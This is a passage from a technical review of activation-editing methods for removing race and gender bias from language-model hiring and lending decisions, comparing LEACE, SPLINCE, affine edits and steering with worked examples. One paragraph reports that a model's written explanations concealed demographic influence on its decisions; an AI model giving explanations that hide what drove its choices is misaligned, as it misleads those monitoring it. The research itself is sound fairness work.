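| Admissions profile as a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | −37 points | Removing a random subspace: 6.5, +23 points |
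| Admissions profile that states race | 22.3 | 4.8 | +21 points | Averaging the whole activation: 5.1, +16 points |

Removing a random subspace achieved much of the reduction that makes the hiring result look successful. With the bulleted list, Gemma rejected nearly everyone. When the profile stated the applicant's race, the edit did about as well as averaging everything at that layer, so the result provides little evidence about the race subspace itself.

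Besides having a different layout, the list prompt gave the university's acceptance rate as 20% instead of 1%, which might also have changed how Gemma handled the application. Transfer worked better in the opposite direction. A subspace fitted to the list reduced BiasScore on ordinary text from 10.9 to 6.4 with little change in acceptances. Nguyen and Tan call this asymmetry puzzling. LLaMA's subspaces did not transfer usefully, and in one test the edited model accepted every applicant.

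### Race and ethnicity cues in three models

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, looked for individual neurons instead of a large subspace. They studied Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on toxic and neutral statements about minority groups and on real clinical notes. The notes mention race directly or suggest it through a patient's language or country of origin.

For each model, they trained linear classifiers to predict the group from final-layer activations. They then searched the last four layers for neurons whose output pointed in the same direction as a classifier, and checked which words each neuron made more likely.

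The neurons represented several concepts related to race rather than a single one. Some promoted group labels such as "Asian", while others promoted countries, languages or Chinese surnames. Neurons associated with Native Americans often promoted words such as "colonial". The emphasis differed between the three models, and the neurons did not respond consistently to the groups they supposedly represented.

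Direct and indirect cues also led to partly different neurons. The classifier direction for Black patients pointed towards words such as "African" in clinical notes that stated a patient's race, but towards Haiti and the Caribbean in notes that only suggested it. The indirect direction for White patients pointed towards Russia in all three models, because Russian was the most common language among the White patients in those notes. Using that direction might therefore have little effect for a White applicant named Scott.

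Hu and colleagues then asked the models to name a patient's race from the indirect cues. Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. On cases the models had got wrong, the researchers reversed and amplified the output of selected neurons. Doing this to the neurons found from direct mentions removed the main wrong label in all three models, but doing it to those found from indirect mentions left some of the errors. Activity again did not indicate effect in Llama, where the "Asian" neurons found from indirect mentions were more active than those found from direct mentions but influenced the answer less.

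This experiment favours the direct neurons, because the task was to produce a racial label and these neurons promote racial labels. An employer's model produces a score, which could depend more on associations with countries or languages. Testing only on errors also makes success easier, because suppressing the word "Asian" will correct a White patient's label even if it would make an Asian patient's label wrong.

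### Whether there is one stable feature

The results are evidence against a single race feature that works for every model, cue and prompt. Tripathy and Buckmann also found no SAE units specific to race in their mortgage prompts. Researchers still derive what they call race directions from very different materials. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) fits its race vector to pairs of texts in African American and mainstream English, whereas Tripathy and Buckmann use names. Both directions may be useful, but they are not necessarily the same.

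The evidence for stability is better for gender. Cyberey and colleagues tested the direction they had fitted to descriptive sentences on a task where Qwen 1.8B had to fill in missing pronouns. An activation's position along the direction still correlated at 0.82 with the model's preference for female or male pronouns. But zero no longer marked the neutral point. Most of the new prompts fell on the female side of it, including many where the model preferred male pronouns, so the original edit corrected those too little. Results improved when they subtracted the new task's average activation and used a stronger edit.

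*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) found that subspaces for tasks such as antonyms and national capitals also worked nearly as well in a new context as in the original one. The method can therefore find subspaces that transfer, even though race subspaces transfer poorly. Race may be harder because models infer it from many kinds of evidence, each with its own associations.

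In the hiring example, suppose the model keeps one inference from names and another from dialect:

score = 40 + 5 × experience − 8g(name) − 8g(dialect)

A researcher who compares résumés that differ only in the name would find g(name). Setting it to 0 would equalize the scores within each pair, but an applicant whose cover letter used African American English would still lose 8 points. The researcher would discover this only by testing pairs that differ in dialect. The edit could also fail under a new prompt, which might move the inference about race to another layer or shift its neutral value. The test pairs therefore need to use the employer's actual prompt and include signals of race that weren't used to find the feature.

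## Edits that give every applicant the same feature value

Nguyen and Tan's symmetric edit gave every applicant the same values in a whole subspace. Other researchers edit a single direction u, scaled to length 1. An activation v has a position along u, written ⟨v, u⟩, and the simplest edit subtracts that component:

v′ = v − ⟨v, u⟩u

Researchers call this projecting the direction out. It moves everyone to position 0, which may be far from any value the model normally produces. Affine concept editing moves everyone to a chosen position b instead:

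v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

The usual choice for b is halfway between the average positions of the two groups.

In the hiring example, u points along the inferred-group feature g and b is 0.5, so the term −8g equals −4 for every applicant. The group averages become 40 + 30 − 4 = 66 and 40 + 20 − 4 = 56. The edit removes the 8 points of the gap that came through the inferred group and leaves the 10 that came through experience.

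The researcher can give every applicant the same value of g without knowing which group the model favours. This is useful because the favoured group varies between models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 models on more than 24,000 paired job postings each. An OpenAI model from 2023 favoured White applicants by 2.1 percentage points, one from 2024 favoured Black applicants by 0.6 points, and one from 2026 showed no gap. A common value of g suits all three models, whereas a fixed bonus for one group would have been wrong for at least one of them.

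### When experience and group are correlated

The edit to g works because u affects only g. Erasing every trace of group would also affect experience, because group 1 has less experience on average and experience therefore carries information about group.

The standard method for this is least-squares concept erasure, from *LEACE* (2023), which prevents every linear classifier from detecting an attribute in the activations it was fitted to. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, explain that this happens exactly when both groups have the same average activation. Any score that is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates must then have the same average in both groups too. The formula is

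v′ = v − W⁻¹PW(v − μ)

where μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that every direction has variance 1 and the coordinates are uncorrelated. P projects onto the direction in which the rescaled activations vary with group, and W⁻¹ undoes the rescaling. Among all edits of this linear kind that equalise the averages, LEACE changes the activations least. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that ordinary projection is the special case in which the activations already have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlations.

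Take an activation with two coordinates, (experience, g), and two equally large groups. The group averages are (6, 0) and (4, 1). For these data, LEACE works out as follows:

- Group 0: (experience, 0) becomes (experience − 1, 0.5)
- Group 1: (experience, 1) becomes (experience + 1, 0.5)

Both groups now average (5, 0.5), with a mean score of 61. The edit has removed both the 8-point penalty and the 10 points that came through experience. Of two applicants with 6 years of experience each, the one in group 1 now scores 71 and the other scores 61. Every score equals 61 + 5U, where U is an applicant's experience relative to their group's average. This ranks applicants in the same order as the counterfactually fair scorer 70 + 5U, so LEACE has enforced the stricter criterion, which forbids the path through experience.

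An affine edit can do worse if the researcher finds its direction from unmatched résumés. The group averages differ by (−2, 1), and editing along that direction also gives both groups an average of 61. But the edit keeps a fifth of each extra year in the experience coordinate and moves two-fifths of a unit into g. An extra year then adds 1 point through experience and subtracts 3.2 through g, so more experienced applicants score lower. The exact figures depend on measuring experience in years. LEACE avoids this particular problem because it rescales the coordinates first.

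Real activations have thousands of coordinates, which makes it easier to separate group from experience, but the loss can still be large. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, erased gender from a model that identified professors from short biographies. They varied how strongly profession correlated with gender in the training data. When 90% of the men and 10% of the women were professors, LEACE left only 7% of the squared covariance between the activations and the profession.

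### Erasing the group while keeping a task signal

Holstege and colleagues proposed a remedy, known as SPLINCE, that adds a second condition to the first:

Cov(v′, group) = 0

Cov(v′, task) = Cov(v, task)

The analyst chooses the task variable, which would be experience in the hiring example. A solution exists as long as the group and the task do not covary with the activations in the same direction.

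However, preserving this covariance does not preserve the legitimate path. Before the edit, the covariance with experience came partly from differences between the groups and partly from differences within them. The first condition removes the between-group part, so SPLINCE has to enlarge the differences within groups to keep the total the same. In the example, scores become 61 + 8U. Both groups still average 61, but two applicants with 6 years of experience each are now 16 points apart.

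Tests on Llama models show a similar distortion. Holstege and colleagues gave the models prompts about professions and measured how factual and stereotypical gender information affected their preference for "he" over "she" as the next word. "Waitress", for example, indicates gender as a matter of fact, while "nurse" only has a stereotype attached. LEACE and SPLINCE both removed most of the stereotype effect, but neither kept the factual effect at its original size. In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit increase in the factual score originally multiplied the odds of "he" by 15.7. The multiplier was 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLINCE. In Llama 3 8B, it fell from 19.0 to 7.7 after LEACE and to 13.4 after SPLINCE. Applying SPLINCE to the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B raised that model's multiplier to 78.

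The choice between the two methods matters here because the rest of the network stays frozen. Holstege and colleagues prove that retraining a final linear layer on the edited activations, without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), would give identical predictions with either method.

He and colleagues show that the problem lies in the goal these methods share. If a score depends only on experience, and one group has less of it, that group's average score must be lower. A linear score with equal group averages must therefore either ignore experience or treat equally experienced members of the two groups differently. Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE, erases only the group differences that remain among people with the same value of the task variable.

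They define it for yes-or-no tasks, but the same idea applies to years of experience. Among applicants with equal experience, the groups in the example differ only in g, so the method needs to erase only g. Matched pairs then receive equal scores. To change the activations as little as possible, though, the method replaces g with the value predicted from experience, so the formula becomes 31 + 6 × experience, just as it did when a regression dropped the group variable.

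| Edit | Group 0, 6 years | Group 1, 6 years | Group 0, 9 years | Average, group 0 | Average, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 62 | 85 | 70 | 52 |
| g set to 0.5 | 66 | 66 | 81 | 66 | 56 |
| Affine edit along the unmatched difference | 61 | 56.6 | 54.4 | 61 | 61 |
| LEACE | 61 | 71 | 76 | 61 | 61 |
| SPLINCE, keeping experience | 61 | 77 | 85 | 61 | 61 |
| Task-conditional LEACE | 67 | 67 | 85 | 67 | 55 |

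Only the edit in the second row removes the penalty while keeping each year worth 5 points. That edit requires a direction that contains only the inferred group, so matched pairs are important for finding one.

He and colleagues studied the problem in images, not language models. Their main dataset had 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Before any edit, a linear classifier ranked a random image with a collapsed lung above a random image without one 91% of the time. This fell to 73% after LEACE and to 87% after the task-conditional version. LEACE also made treated cases harder to detect than untreated ones, a reversal like the one between 61 and 71 in the table.

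A small neural network trained on the LEACE-edited images still reached 90%. Among patients with the same diagnosis, another classifier still ranked a patient with a tube above one without 77% of the time. LEACE had hidden the information from linear classifiers but hadn't removed it. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so they might recover both the experience and the group that LEACE was supposed to hide.

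The task-conditional method needs examples labelled with both the attribute and the qualification, and some combinations can be rare. In the X-ray data, only about 100 of the images used to fit the edit had a tube but no collapsed lung. In tests on 85 pairs of facial attributes, the method outperformed LEACE only where the two attributes were strongly associated.

### Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests

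The best-known test of a symmetric edit in hiring is *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). They took 111 real résumés from information technology and gave each one names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White, male or female applicant. The model decided whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, and they averaged the results over all four.

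The tests covered commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and 4 Sonnet, and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and open ones (Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-3 12B and 27B, and Mistral Small 24B). All are now several generations old. With a simple prompt, the instructions seemed to work, and the racial gap in interview rates was below 2 percentage points in each of the open models.

The researchers then made the prompt more realistic by adding a company's name, job locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests, they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, favouring Black over White applicants and women over men. For individual instructions, the gaps reached 15 points. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

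The models' written reasoning gave no sign of the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, but its explanations never mentioned race or gender. An employer who monitored only the explanations would have missed the bias.

Karvonen and Marks edited the four open models, since editing requires access to the activations. They found the race and gender directions in a separate synthetic dataset of decision scenarios, in four steps:

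1. Compute the difference of means between the groups at each layer, over all token positions.
2. Divide each coordinate by its standard deviation.
3. Scale the result to length 1 to get u, and set b halfway between the two groups' positions along u.
4. Apply the affine edit for race and gender at every layer and token position.

Dividing by the standard deviation is a partial version of the rescaling in LEACE, because it ignores correlations between coordinates. Karvonen and Marks first tried projecting the directions out, but this left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The models could still give valid answers after affine editing.

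The next table gives the results with Meta's description in the prompt. Positive gaps favour Black applicants or, in the test described below, applicants affiliated with a historically Black college. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

| Model | Gap by name, before → after | Gap by college, before → after | MMLU loss | Acceptance rate in the name test, before → after |
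|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 2.3 → 0.3 | 0.5 | 80% → 79% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.6 → 1.0 | 1.1 | 83% → 87% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 7.6 → −2.1 | 3.7 | 54% → 67% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 7.6 → −1.0 | 0.1 | 40% → 33% |

The edit kept every average gap below 2.5 points, including the gender gaps and the gaps in a second set of prompts that combined General Motors' description with the top-10% rule. This is good evidence about the illegitimate path, since the gaps by name come from matched pairs. The directions also transferred to the résumés from different texts, whereas Nguyen and Tan's subspaces often failed to transfer even between prompt formats.

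Some gaps under individual instructions are larger than the averages. The edited Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 points under another. These gaps partly cancel in its average gender gap, which is 0.7 points. An employer would use one prompt, so the relevant gap is the one for that prompt.

### Whether the legitimate path survived

Karvonen and Marks cite the small MMLU losses and a change of at most 1.8 points in the average acceptance rate as evidence that the edit did little other damage. Neither result measures whether qualifications still affect the decision.

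If a model that picks the 50 most experienced of 100 applicants for interviews were edited to pick 50 at random, its acceptance rate would stay at 50%, the expected gap between matched résumés would be zero, and it could still answer every MMLU question correctly. MMLU can reveal general damage, as it did for Gemma-3 12B, but it doesn't test how a model compares applicants.

The 1.8-point limit also applies only to the simple prompts, where the models accepted 86–95% of applicants and had little bias to correct. With Meta's description, changes in the acceptance rate ranged from −6.8 to +13.5 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to the correction of bias.

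That explanation does not fit Gemma-3 12B. The model accepted 48% of White and 59% of Black applicants before the edit, and 67% of both groups after it. Removing only the influence of race might have brought both rates to a value between 48% and 59%, just as setting g to 0.5 gives both applicants in a matched pair 66 points instead of 70 and 62. Removing gender bias doesn't explain the increase either, since the model had accepted only 55% of women before the edit. The edit seems to have made the model more lenient in general, either because the directions carried other information or because later layers responded unusually to the halfway value.

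Mistral's results are easier to explain as a pure correction. Before the edit, it accepted 34% of White and 46% of Black applicants. Afterwards it accepted about 33% of both, almost entirely because it rejected more Black applicants. Rates within matched pairs can be equalized by accepting more applicants or by rejecting more, so two employers using the same kind of edit could see opposite effects on who gets interviews.

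These shifts do not prove that the models stopped responding to experience, because a more lenient model may still rank applicants in the right order. The published acceptance rates don't separate stronger applicants from weaker ones, so they can't show whether the ranking survived. The synthetic scenarios vary the demographic signal while holding the rest of the text fixed, which should keep the direction closer to (0, 1) than to (−2, 1) in the two-dimensional example. But names can still suggest education or income, and because the edit is applied at every layer and token, any contamination of the direction can affect the result at many points.

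Editing one attribute may also affect others. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested four methods, two of them based on projection, on ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They measured how often each model preferred a stereotyped sentence to one that contradicted the stereotype. Reducing one kind of bias, such as racial bias, frequently increased another or made the model less coherent. Those experiments did not involve hiring, and Karvonen and Marks's affine edit is gentler than full projection. Still, an edit that removes a résumé scorer's racial gap could create a religious one, which Karvonen and Marks's tests would not detect.

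### The college-affiliation test

Karvonen and Marks also removed the names and signalled race through a college affiliation instead. They added a line saying the applicant belonged to the alumni technology network of Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or of Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly White. They chose colleges of broadly similar standing from the same regions. All four open models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges, by 2 to 8 points on average, and the edit reduced the gap to about 2 points or less.

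The edit may have removed a proxy, a qualification, or some of both. As in the earlier Howard example, a college can affect the score through both the training and the race that the model infers from it. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college may also signal prestige, region and academic focus. Their main evidence for a racial explanation is that editing a race direction derived from a dataset unrelated to these résumés removed most of the gap.

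That makes it likely that the edit blocked at least some influence of inferred race, but it may also have removed information about training. If the race direction also encoded a general impression of someone's education, editing it would shrink the gap through both paths, and the result would look the same.

The size of the remaining gap doesn't show whether the edit removed only the racial inference. An edit that did so should preserve any difference in how the model rates the colleges' training. A gap near zero could mean that the model rates them equally, or that the edit erased a difference it should have kept. Karvonen and Marks picked colleges of similar standing, so there may have been little legitimate difference to erase. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B favoured Georgetown and Emory by 2.1 points, which might reflect a remaining difference in how it rates the colleges, an overcorrection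 for race, or noise. A better test would compare two colleges with the same racial signal but different academic strengths, because an edit that affects only inferred race should leave the gap between them unchanged.

The edit lowered Mistral's acceptance rate for the Howard and Morehouse résumés from 62% to 51%, but lowered the rate for Georgetown and Emory only from 54% to 52%. If the original advantage came from inferred race, the edit removed an unjustified bonus, but if some of it reflected what the model had learned about training at Howard and Morehouse, their graduates lost credit for a qualification.

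## Edits that push the feature in one direction

A directional edit moves a feature by some amount instead of fixing its value. The most common version, additive steering, adds the same vector to everyone's activations:

v′ = v + αu

Here u is the direction and α sets the strength, which can be negative. A researcher can also shift one group only, to bring its members to the baseline value. People call both of these steering, but they have different effects on the hiring example, where score = 40 + 5 × experience − 8g:

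| Edit | Average, group 0 | Average, group 1 | Gap between averages | Gap in a matched pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 52 | 18 | 8 |
| Lower g by 1 for everyone | 78 | 60 | 18 | 8 |
| Set g to 0 for group 1 only | 70 | 60 | 10 | 0 |

Lowering g by 1 for everyone adds 8 points to every score. The ranking and the penalty for a group 1 name stay the same. Correcting group 1 removes the penalty and keeps the 10 points that come through experience.

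### Shifting everyone by the same amount

A yes-or-no decision can make the uniform shift look better than it is. Suppose the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 65. Two applicants with 6 years of experience and different names score 70 and 62, so the name decides who gets an interview. After the shift they score 78 and 70, and both get one. Two applicants with 4 years of experience and different names score 60 and 52, so neither gets an interview. After the shift they score 68 and 60, and the name now decides who gets one. The edit would appear to work in an audit of only the more experienced applicants.

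Probabilities can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a network converts an internal score to a probability with the usual S-shaped curve, and changing a name lowers the score by 1. Near the middle of the curve, that might lower the probability from 50% to 27%. If an edit adds 3 to the internal scores for both names, the probabilities become 95% and 88%. The gap shrinks from 23 points to 7, although the name affects the internal score as much as before.

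This may explain part of the result in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*. The researchers steered TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables instead of text, on two tasks, predicting urinary tract infections in young children and predicting whether defendants would reoffend. They computed four race vectors and tried each on both tasks, measuring the average change in predicted probability when race changed. At the strength they chose, steering reduced this average by 0.02 to 0.15 in seven of the eight tests. In the eighth, the average fell slightly at first, then rose as they increased the strength, and ended 0.17 higher than without steering.

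One of the vectors with large reductions also lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points, which could happen if the push drove many predictions towards one end of the curve. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. However, disabling the steered layer removed only 1.6% of the effect of race, so steering probably didn't work mainly by cancelling what that layer contributed.

The reductions came mostly through the direct effect of race, but "direct" here means only that the influence bypassed one chosen layer of the network. The result therefore doesn't show whether steering preserved the influence of legitimate mediators such as medical history.

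### Correcting one group to the baseline

Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, worked out the smallest edit that gives one group the same average activation as another while leaving the other group alone. Among affine edits, which multiply an activation by a matrix and add a constant, it is a simple shift:

v′ = v + (μ₀ − μ₁) for group 1

v′ = v for group 0

μ₀ and μ₁ are the two groups' average activations. Like LEACE, the shift hides the group from linear classifiers.

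The effect on hiring depends on which résumés are averaged. With ordinary résumés, the averages in the two-coordinate example (experience, g) are (6, 0) for group 0 and (4, 1) for group 1, so the shift adds two years of experience to every group 1 applicant and lowers g by 1. Group 1 applicants with 4 and 7 years then score 70 and 85. These are the counterfactually fair scores, so the shift blocks the path through experience too. With matched pairs, the averages differ only in g, so the same applicants score 60 and 75, as path-specific fairness requires.

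Singh and colleagues also derive an edit, called MiMiC, that matches the groups' covariances as well as their averages, because activations can still cluster by gender after the averages match. In hiring, this would make the decisions less fair. If experience had a standard deviation of 2 years in group 0 and 1 year in group 1, matching the spread would double each group 1 applicant's distance from the group's average. An extra year of experience would then be worth 10 points in group 1 and 5 in group 0.

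*On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) builds on MiMiC by searching for a better distribution to steer towards. Its test case is a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies. The aim is to recognise nurses, for example, equally often whether they are men or women. This is a reasonable goal for a classifier, but it constrains only group rates, so changing a name could still change the prediction for many individuals if the changes balanced out.

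Even a shift computed from matched pairs is right only on average. Suppose the model infers group by degree, and g averages 0.1 in group 0 and 0.9 in group 1. The correction subtracts 0.8 from g for every group 1 applicant. Someone in group 1 with an ambiguous name might start at 0.3 and end at −0.5, which turns a penalty of 2.4 points into a bonus of 4. An equally experienced group 0 applicant with g at 0.1 still loses 0.8 points. Setting g to 0.1 for both would give them the same score.

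### Using the applicant's group

The shift depends on the applicant's group, so the system needs to know the group whenever it makes a decision. A symmetric edit doesn't require this because it replaces whatever value the feature has.

In the basic hiring example, the employer gains nothing by using the label. Setting g to 0 for everyone also gives averages of 70 and 60, because group 0 is already at 0. An employer that looks up an applicant's race to adjust the score is treating people differently by race, with the legal risks described earlier, even if it only wants to cancel a penalty. A rule that sets the same value for everyone should be easier to defend legally.

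The employer may not know the applicant's group either. It could use a model to predict the group, but then some applicants would get the wrong correction. If the model classified a group 0 applicant as group 1, the edit would lower g from 0 to −1 and the applicant would gain 8 points.

There is one technical argument for editing only one group, which is that an edit can do harm where none is needed. Chiappa and Gillam ran into this in their census test, where men were the baseline. Men's records needed no correction, but the researchers first passed everyone's records through the procedure. They then tried correcting only women:

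| Training steps | Accuracy, correcting everyone | Accuracy, correcting women only |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 81.7% | 82.8% |
| 8,000 | 80.2% | 80.1% |
| 15,000 | 79.4% | 80.9% |
| 20,000 | 74.0% | 76.4% |

Correcting only women was more accurate than correcting everyone at three of the four stages, probably because the procedure loses some information about each person it processes. An edit to a language model could also lose information if it changed more than the model's inference about the applicant's group. In that case, using a cleaner feature would be better than editing only group 1 applicants, because the information loss would affect only them.

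### When group changes the value of experience

As noted earlier, the choice of baseline matters more if a year of experience is worth a different amount in each group. Suppose

score = 40 + 5E − 2gE

where E is years of experience. A year is worth 5 points in group 0 and 3 in group 1. The averages are:

| | 6 years, as in group 0 | 4 years, as in group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Read as group 0 | 70 | 60 |
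| Read as group 1 | 58 | 52 |

The groups still average 70 and 52, but the direct effect now depends on which group we start from. If the model treats group 0 applicants as group 1, their average falls by 12 points, from 70 to 58, while treating group 1 applicants as group 0 raises their average by only 8, from 52 to 60. The change is smaller for group 1 because its applicants have less experience, so they lose less from the lower rate.

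A uniform shift makes this worse. Lowering g by 1 for everyone raises the value of a year to 7 points in group 0 and 5 in group 1. The group averages become 82 and 60, so the gap between them grows from 18 points to 22. Two applicants with 6 years each, one from each group, still differ by 12 points.

Fixing g at any single value removes the direct effect, because everyone then gets the same credit for a year. But the value determines how much credit that is:

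| g for everyone | Value of a year | Average, group 0 | Average, group 1 | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 points | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 4 points | 64 | 56 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 points | 58 | 52 | 6 |

In all three rows, matched applicants receive equal treatment and the remaining gap comes entirely through experience. A symmetric edit therefore requires a choice of baseline, as does Chiappa and Gillam's procedure. Correcting group 1 to g = 0 uses the same baseline as the first row, but this choice is easy to overlook because group 0's scores don't change.

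Path-specific fairness does not determine which row is right, but an employer could check how much an extra year of experience improves job performance. If the improvement is about what 5 points are meant to represent, the model undervalues group 1's experience, and group 0 is a sensible baseline. If it is closer to 3 points, the model overvalues group 0's experience. Using the higher-scoring group as the baseline assumes, without checking, that 5 points is right.

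Without such evidence, the employer could average over the groups. Chiappa and Gillam did this for their altered Berkeley data, drawing the applicant's sex at random in proportion to the numbers of men and women. With two equally large groups, averaging the scores at g = 0 and g = 1 gives 40 + 4E, the same as fixing g at 0.5. If group 0 made up 80% of applicants, the average would be 40 + 4.6E, so the points added for each year would depend on the mix of applicants.

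In a real network, averaging the scores from two runs may give a different result from one run with g set halfway between their values. Suppose a penalty applies only when g exceeds 0.6. The halfway value avoids the penalty, while the average of the two runs includes half of it. Averaging takes twice the computation, but each run uses a value that the network encounters in normal use.

### Steering a mortgage model

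Researchers often use directional edits to find out whether a feature affects decisions at all. Tripathy and Buckmann did this with the race direction they had found in Gemma 3 12B. The model's approval rates for White and Black names were already almost equal, and only 22 of the 1,500 matched pairs got different decisions, 12 favouring the White name and 10 favouring the Black name.

They then added multiples of the average difference between the two kinds of application:

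h′ = h + dαμ

μ is the average difference at one layer, and d is +1 for a push towards the Black average or −1 for a push towards the White average. They tested strengths (α) from 5 to 40 on 100 pairs, in which the model had approved 32 applicants with White names and 31 with Black names.

Nearly all of the 32 approved White-name applications became denials when they were pushed towards the Black average at a strength of 40 in layers 18 to 24 of the model's 48. The same push had little effect in early or late layers. Pushing denied applications in either direction produced hardly any approvals.

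Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model retains a race signal that can affect its decisions, and that the signal works mainly in one direction. The evidence for the first conclusion is stronger than for the second. Their main comparison pushes approved White-name applications towards the Black average and denied Black-name applications towards the White average, so the two groups differ in starting decision as well as direction. The approved applications might have been closer to the borderline, or any large disturbance might make the model deny people. Pushing approved Black-name applications towards the White average would be more informative. The researchers planned this test, but their written results appear to describe it as a test on denied applications, so its outcome is unclear.

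The sample of 32 is small, although a flip rate close to 100% is hard to attribute to chance. The size of the push is a bigger problem, because even the weakest push was five times the average difference that changing the name makes. At layer 24 that difference is about 1% of the size of a typical activation, so a strength of 40 adds a vector about 40% as large as the activation.

A model can be fair on every real application and still react to a push of that size. Suppose the hiring score were

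score = 40 + 5E − 8 × max(0, g − 1)

On real résumés g is 0 or 1, so the name has no effect. Raising g by 40 reduces an applicant's score by at least 312 points, while lowering g changes nothing. This formula reproduces both of the main findings, equal decisions and one-way steering, but the path-specific effect of the name is zero, so there is no unfairness for an edit to remove.

As a placebo test, Tripathy and Buckmann steered with the differences between same-race names. These vectors flipped far fewer decisions, which suggests that the contrast between races matters. But they are also much shorter than the race vector, and the steering formula multiplies the raw difference, so the placebo edits were weaker. A random vector of the same length as the race vector would have been a better control.

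Length also complicates another of their experiments. The difference between the groups grows through the network, to a length of about 1,200 just before the final layer, yet pushes in the late layers had little effect. When the researchers added the difference from layer 46 at layer 24, a strength of 10 flipped all 32 decisions. They infer that the late difference is a real race signal that later layers have learned not to use. That may be right, but the vector from layer 46 is much longer than layer 24's own vector, so adding it at a strength of 10 could be a larger push than adding layer 24's at 40.

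Qwen2.5 14B showed the reverse pattern. Steering mainly changed decisions about applicants with Black names, and the sensitive layers came later in the network. When steered, Llama 3.1 8B often gave neither of the two permitted answers. So even if the asymmetry is real, its direction has to be measured separately for each model.

One-way steering also occurs with biases unrelated to race. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) studied models that give a wrong answer because of a cue in the prompt, such as the user's own opinion. Steering away from the bias lowered the rate of such answers by up to 42 percentage points, while steering towards it raised the rate by at most 7. A researcher who tests a direction by steering towards a bias may therefore learn little about how much steering away would reduce it.

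Tripathy and Buckmann found no SAE units specific to race, although they searched only four layers. The signal may be spread over many units, or the SAEs, with about 16,000 units each, may have been too small to isolate it. Either way, a lender could not have edited inferred race in this model by turning down one of those units.

### Side effects

Two years earlier, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested additive steering with 29 SAE features of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model now many generations old. The researchers added a constant amount of each feature and measured the effect on general knowledge and on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that test for social stereotypes. Steering strengths between −5 and 5 did little damage to general knowledge, but stronger steering did a lot.

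Within that range, the features often affected things they weren't supposed to. One feature responded to discussions of gender bias. Raising its strength from −5 to 5 increased the age bias score by 13% and the gender bias score by 10%, although its label might suggest that the gender bias score would fall. An anti-abortion feature changed answers about immigration by about 22%, compared with 4% for a feature about immigration. Anthropic attributes this to the gap, discussed earlier, between what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output.

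The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how strong steering can damage a model's output. Asked to complete a sentence about a nurse, the unsteered model offered versions with "he" and with "she". With the gender-bias feature set to 5, the model wrote "she" and commented that nursing is a mostly female profession. At 12, it wrote about men in elementary teaching instead of completing the sentence.

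Two features did better. Raising one for "multiple perspectives" to 5 lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability score by 7%, with no loss of accuracy on BBQ. A feature for neutrality reduced bias in all nine categories but slightly lowered accuracy.

These results are of limited use for path-specific fairness, because most of the 29 features represent topics such as sexism or impartiality rather than a model's prediction of a particular person's group. Pushing a résumé scorer towards neutrality in general might make it respond less to names, but it might also make the scorer less likely to distinguish strong applicants from weak ones.

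*Shifting Perspectives* (Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, 2025) steered Mistral 7B towards less stereotyped answers, using a separate vector for each of eight attributes. One test question is about who was driving when police stopped a car carrying David Li and Timothy Schneider. Steering changed the model's answer from Li to unknown. Average accuracy on BBQ rose by 12.8 points, but accuracy on MMLU fell from 50.7% to 46.8%. Beyond a steering strength of 1.6, accuracy on BBQ also fell.

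When the text doesn't identify the driver, the right answer is to decline to guess. A résumé scorer has to give every applicant a score, so the same push might not help there. The side effects also varied. The vector for religion improved answers on BBQ but lowered the model's score on StereoSet, another test of stereotypes, from 87.6 to 83.5. Chand and colleagues found similar spillovers between attributes when they projected directions out, so the problem isn't limited to additive steering.

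### Overcorrection

An edit overcorrects if it replaces a bias with the opposite one. In the basic hiring example, lowering g by 1 for group 1 removes the penalty exactly. Lowering it by 1.5 gives a group 1 applicant with 6 years of experience 74 points, compared with 70 for the matched group 0 applicant. A symmetric edit has no strength setting that could cause this error, but Karvonen and Marks's affine edits still left some small reversals, perhaps because the directions they used were imperfect.

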